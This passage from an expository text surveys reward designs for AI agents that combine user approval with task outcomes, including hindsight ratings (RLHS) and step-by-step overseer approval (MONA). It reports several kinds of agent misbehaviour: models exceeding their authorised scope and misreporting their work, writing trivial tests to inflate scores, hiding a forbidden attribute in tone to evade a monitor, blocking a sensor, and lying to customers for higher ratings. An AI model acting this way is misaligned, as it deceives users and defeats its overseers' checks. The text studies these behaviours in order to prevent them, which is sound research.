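Developers also make these judgements themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. The company confirmed the decision and said the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing.

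According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that a new OpenAI model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) describes the same two failings.

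Both failings damage deference. An agent that exceeds its authority acts alone when it should wait. An agent that misreports its actions may always wait, but its partner still decides based on false information, which raises $p$.

It isn't clear what in the model's training caused this. The evidence doesn't support blaming approval for the false reports and task scores for the overreach. OpenAI had described the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, and credited its improved alignment to changes ranging from early training data to how its answers were graded in reinforcement learning. When so many parts of training change between models, a decline could come from any of them or from several together.

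OpenAI found these problems by testing for them. It had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 after relying on favourable reactions from users who tried it. Such reactions would probably have been a poor guide to GPT-6.1 Astra too, because a user who gets a confident but false account of finished work has no reason to complain.

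## Training rules that use both signals

A user may not notice that an agent's report is false, and an agent can raise its task score while overstepping its authority. Several research groups have therefore built rewards that use both approval and results. Their designs differ in who judges the agent and in whether the judge knows the outcome.

### Weights and floors

The simplest rule adds the two signals together. If $J$ is the joint outcome, $A$ is approval, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1, the developer trains the agent to maximise

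$$(1-w)\,J + w\,A$$

Suppose a developer has three versions of a coding agent. $J$ is how many tasks out of 100 a programmer and the agent finish together, and $A$ is the programmer's average rating of the agent out of 100. The numbers are made up.

| Agent | Joint outcome | Approval | Total at $w = 0.3$ | Total at $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 90 | 40 | 75 | 65 |
| Steady | 80 | 55 | 72.5 | 67.5 |
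| Charming | 60 | 90 | 69 | 75 |

Blunt wins when the weight on approval, $w$, is 0.3, and Charming wins when it is 0.5, with the change at 0.375. Steady never wins, because Blunt beats it whenever $w$ is below 0.4 and Charming beats it whenever $w$ is above about 0.36. The effect of a given weight also depends on the rating scale. If programmers rated the agents out of 10 instead of 100, Blunt would beat Charming by 47 to 34.5 at a weight of 0.5.

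A developer who wants Steady can set a floor instead, and maximise the outcome among agents that people like well enough:

$$\max\; J \quad \text{subject to} \quad A \geq c$$

With $c = 50$, Blunt drops out and Steady beats Charming on results. The floor also gives no reward for approval above 50, so an agent that has reached it has no reason to become more charming, whereas a weighted sum rewards every extra point of approval. An agent below the floor can still use flattery to reach it.

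The approval floor has to apply to each user or session, not just to the average. An agent that behaved like Blunt in four of every five sessions and like Charming in the fifth would average 50 for approval and 84 for results. It would beat Steady while annoying people in most sessions.

Developers often enforce an approval floor $c$ with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. The agent maximises $J + \lambda(A - c)$, and the training procedure raises $\lambda$ when approval is below $c$ and lowers it when approval is above $c$. Since no weight selects Steady in this example, the procedure could swing between Blunt and Charming. The developer would then have to save versions during training and pick the best one that meets the floor.

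A developer could also set a floor on predictability, for example by requiring that people correctly forecast the agent's next action 80% of the time. This would protect their ability to catch errors, but the agent could meet the requirement by doing only easy, obvious work.

### Behaviour measures in place of ratings

Siu and colleagues suggest replacing people's ratings in training with measures of behaviour that a program can compute while AI agents play each other. They propose a reward for Hanabi that blends the score with such measures, including how often the agent makes visibly bad moves. One version would be

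$$\text{reward} = \text{score} - w_1 D + w_2 P$$

where $D$ is how often the agent discards a card it knows it could play, and $P$ is how often it plays a card it knows is playable.

They also suggest that the correlations in their study of 241 players could help set the weights. With RandomBot excluded, each extra point of team score went with a teamwork rating 0.2 points higher, while discarding a known playable card on an extra 0.1% of turns went with a rating 0.9 points lower. Weights taken directly from these figures would count that small change in discards as much as 4 points of team score, in a game where the maximum is 25. A reward with these weights would mostly predict people's ratings, so a developer who also cares about the score has to decide separately how much the score should count.

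Using some of these correlations as training weights would reward mistakes. With RandomBot included, agents that more often played a card they knew to be unplayable got higher ratings ($r = 0.33$). This is probably because RandomBot loses so early that it rarely gets the chance to make this mistake, and people rate it badly for everything else. Without RandomBot, the correlation is about zero. Instantaneous coordination, which measures how closely one player's move is tied to the partner's next move, best predicted ratings. But Siu and colleagues had to fit a curve to it, so it doesn't supply a single weight.

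They did not train an agent on the blend, so nobody knows whether people would like the result. Penalising visible blunders should remove one source of annoyance, and an agent can't easily fake the improvement because the program counts the blunders directly. But an agent can avoid every blunder on the list and still ignore its partner's hints.

### Ratings given after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), keep approval as the training signal but change when people give it. They do this because someone who rates advice straight away is rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and the advice itself can change that prediction.

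They call what the person expects at that moment the foresight value:

$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the person's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ is the true state of the world, and $b$ is what the person believes about it. $EU$ is how well things will turn out for them, given what they will go on to do. The hindsight value has the same form, but replaces the person's beliefs with a model of the world, $P^W$, that does not depend on what the agent said:

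$$\overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, but none of the three on sale is 8K. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot claims that one of them is 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, the foresight value of the conversation is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, but the hindsight value is −1 because the set is unsuitable. A chatbot that admits none of them is 8K gets 0 on both. Immediate ratings therefore favour the lie over the truth, and hindsight ratings reverse that preference.

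Making people live with bad purchases would be slow and unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. They trained small chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger language model played the customer, made the decision, simulated the result and compared pairs of conversations. When the larger model compared them before it was shown the result, training raised the shopping chatbot's satisfaction ratings, but the true value to customers fell below zero. Both rose when the model was first shown whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.

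They then tested two versions of a shopping chatbot on 200 people, each of whom used one version. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight feedback (RLHS) |
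|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, but one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Although the training covered only shopping, its effects carried over to other tasks. On a benchmark of how well models avoid making things up, the original model scored 0.44 on average, the hindsight version 0.50 and the immediate-feedback version 0.43.

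This is the best evidence that the timing of approval matters, because real people used the chatbots. However, the case was easy because each shopper had one requirement, and a single fact determined whether the purchase met it. Liang and colleagues accept that advice with long, complicated consequences will need a more elaborate simulation. Training this way would also still not penalize errors that never come to light.

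The simulation can also be wrong. If the simulator wrongly treated every extended warranty as a good purchase, the agent would learn to sell warranties. Liang and colleagues argue that the agent has no incentive to distort the simulated result because its words don't affect the model of the world, but its words do affect what the customer buys.

Two methods for agents that act in a software environment use real results instead of simulated ones. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an action the agent has already performed, such as picking up an apple in a simulated kitchen, and scores that same action again with its result in view. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) trains an agent to match the choices of a teacher model that has access to the result, so that the agent can later act well without it. Both methods use a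 model as the judge. They are better suited to steps that visibly fail than to choices whose results appear much later, such as a purchase that somebody regrets after a month.

### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

An agent rewarded for results has an incentive to use the early steps of a long task to make its later steps look good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a high reward that none could earn alone. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the incentive by not passing reward back from later steps to earlier ones.

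An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j > t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

The sum is what lets an early step earn credit for a later payoff. MONA replaces it with an overseer's opinion:

$$r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the chances of success later. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the step led to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

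Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that writes tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, so its code could pass them easily. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

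In a second test, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it hid the nationality in the tone of its rewrites. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised the applicant's low debt. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it warned that the same finances left very little to spare. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

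In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid it, so the monitor was not the cause.

The third test is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game once it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step, with at most 50 steps. If it blocks the camera with one box first, it can push both in and earn at least 1.5, while doing the job properly earns less than 1. Under ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never blocked the camera, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

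### What step-by-step approval costs

An overseer can only approve of plans they can follow, so the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think developers can still find and fix most reward hacking. They see it as useful when a developer can trust neither the measured results nor their own ability to spot cheating.

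MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from taking a single step that looks better than it is. A chatbot can flatter a user in one message. In the programming test, the model could still have cheated in one step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent loses any incentive to control later states and rewards, but it keeps an incentive to influence the approval of its current step.

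The other difficulty is finding an overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the camera game with two simple classifiers. One predicts how likely an action is to lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicts how likely it is to lead to cheating. The approval is the first prediction minus the second. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

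Heath trained agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result therefore shows that a weak overseer can leave the agent with too little guidance to learn the job, but not that an imperfect overseer is safe.

The idea goes back to a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano, who also suggested rewarding deference. His approval-directed agent takes whichever action it expects its overseer would rate highest after thinking at length. The agent is limited by the overseer's ability as well as its own, but its failures should be milder. If the overseer is careless, the agent does careless work, whereas an agent with the wrong goal keeps pursuing it even when the overseer objects.

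The ratings still have to reflect the stakes. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best choice 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If the overseer would instead rate a safe detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound, the agent takes the detour.

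### Whether the judge should know the result

In RLHS, Liang and colleagues want the judge to learn the result because an agent can distort a person's predictions, but in MONA, Farquhar and colleagues want to withhold it because an agent can distort the result itself.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of hindsight in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model make a decision on each rewritten application and used the quality of that decision as approval. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of the text, this time to steer the fixed copy. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer. They would address flattery separately, for example by giving overseers better tools for checking answers.

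Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for MONA's overseer to judge a step. At the cautious end, the overseer asks whether the step would help if they had to finish the job themselves. Next, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, and the paper usually prefers this option. Further along, the overseer simulates the outcome. At the far end, they wait for the real outcome, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Each move along this range lets the agent pursue more good ideas but also gives it more ways to cheat. RLHS belongs with the methods that use simulated outcomes.

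The choice probably depends on the length of the task and how easily someone can check the result. A conversation about a television is short, and the shopper soon learns whether the advice was true, so judging the advice in hindsight removes the main way to cheat. A coding agent that writes its own tests over several days can shape the result that the judge would see. Approving each step is safer in that case, if the overseer understands the steps. The evidence for hindsight is also stronger so far, since it includes 200 people, while MONA's overseers were language models and formulas.

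### Separate rewards for the task, the questions and the user

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, split the approval part of the reward into specific behaviours. Their agent earns

$$R = R_{\text{Prod}} + R_{\text{Proact}} + R_{\text{Pers}}$$

$R_{\text{Prod}}$ measures success at the task. $R_{\text{Proact}}$ scores the questions the agent asks the user. It adds 0.05 if they are all easy to answer, and subtracts 0.1 for each one the user can't help with and 0.5 for each one that would take the user extra work, such as reading through code. $R_{\text{Pers}}$ adds 0.05 if the agent follows the user's communication preferences and subtracts points if it doesn't.

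In one task, the agent had to find which functions in a software project needed changing to fix a bug. The researchers used a language model to shorten the bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11, so the agent often needed to ask for details. Another language model played the user, with one of 20 preferences, such as answering only multiple-choice questions. The agent trained on 12 of these preferences, and the researchers tested it on all 20. The table gives scores out of 100 for agents trained on different parts of the reward.

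| Training reward | Task success | Questions | Fit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and fit | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task and questions | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on the task alone made the agent better at the task but worse at following people's preferences. Adding the other two rewards fixed the second problem and lowered task success by only half a point. So people's preferences and results conflicted very little here, and a developer who required a score of at least 50 on each of the two user measures would choose the agent trained on all three rewards.

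The size of the penalties matters. Without any bonus or penalty for questions, an agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and about half were good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81, and 90% were good. With both penalties and the bonus, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good. This addresses Cursor's problem with needless questions.

It doesn't close the gap completely. The training procedure limits the total reward to between 0 and 1, so an agent that fails the task entirely can't score below 0 however many tiresome questions it asks. It can lose at most the two bonuses, which total 0.10, so an agent that expects to fail has little reason to avoid bothering the user.

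Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work on 100 real software bugs with three agents, giving 300 evaluations in all. The trained agent averaged an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for OpenAI's GPT-5. It solved 71% of the problems, about the same as the original model's 70%, while GPT-5 solved 85%. Participants could look at the official fix, so their ratings were better informed than a typical thumbs-up rating.

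The result shows both the value and the danger of training on how an agent works with people. Better communication closed nearly all of the ratings gap between the trained agent and GPT-5, even though GPT-5 solved 14 more problems in every 100. A company that went by ratings would have considered the two about equal. Participants also criticised the trained agent for asking too many general questions, and for asking again after they had said they didn't know.

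*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) went further and left task success out of the reward. Its agent helps people with jobs such as booking a restaurant, and it earns reward only for asking good questions, as judged by another language model, and for presenting them in the right format. Its task completion rate rose from about 26% to 46%, and its conversations did not get longer. Most of the work in these tasks is finding out what the user wants, so rewarding only questions would probably do less for an agent that has to fix a difficult bug after the user has explained it.

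### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who judges | When | What an agent can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of outcome and approval | The task measure and the people rating | Usually as soon as the work ends | Whichever signal is easier to raise |
| Outcome with a floor on approval | The task measure and the people rating | Usually as soon as the work ends | Ratings up to the floor, then the task measure |
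| Task score with behaviour measures (Siu and colleagues) | A program that counts listed moves | During play between AI agents | Annoying habits that aren't on the list |
| Hindsight ratings (Liang and colleagues) | An evaluator who learns the result | After a simulated or real result | Results that never come to light, and mistakes in the simulation |
| Step-by-step approval (Farquhar and colleagues) | An overseer who predicts usefulness | After each step, before later results | Single steps that look better than they are |
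| Separate rewards (Sun and colleagues) | A task check, fixed rules and a simulated user | At the end of the session | The simulated user's idea of an easy question |

In all of the experiments above, models or programs judged the agents during training, even where the rule is meant for people. An agent can therefore learn to please a simulated person in ways that a real one would dislike. Sun and colleagues checked part of this risk by testing their agent with four other language models as the user. Its task score stayed between 55 and 58, but all four models came from the same company as the one used in training. With real programmers, the agent asked more questions that took effort to answer than the other two agents did, although training had penalised those questions most heavily.

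*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method for making simulated users more realistic. The method starts with a recorded conversation and a written description of the user. Simulators built on several models each play the user from that description, and a judge compares their behaviour with the real person's. The method then revises the description to correct the differences and repeats the process. A description can seem reasonable but omit what made the person act as they did, and the omission becomes clear only when a simulator uses the description to reproduce their behaviour. Developers could use the same check to find cases where a simulated user approves of something the real user rejected.
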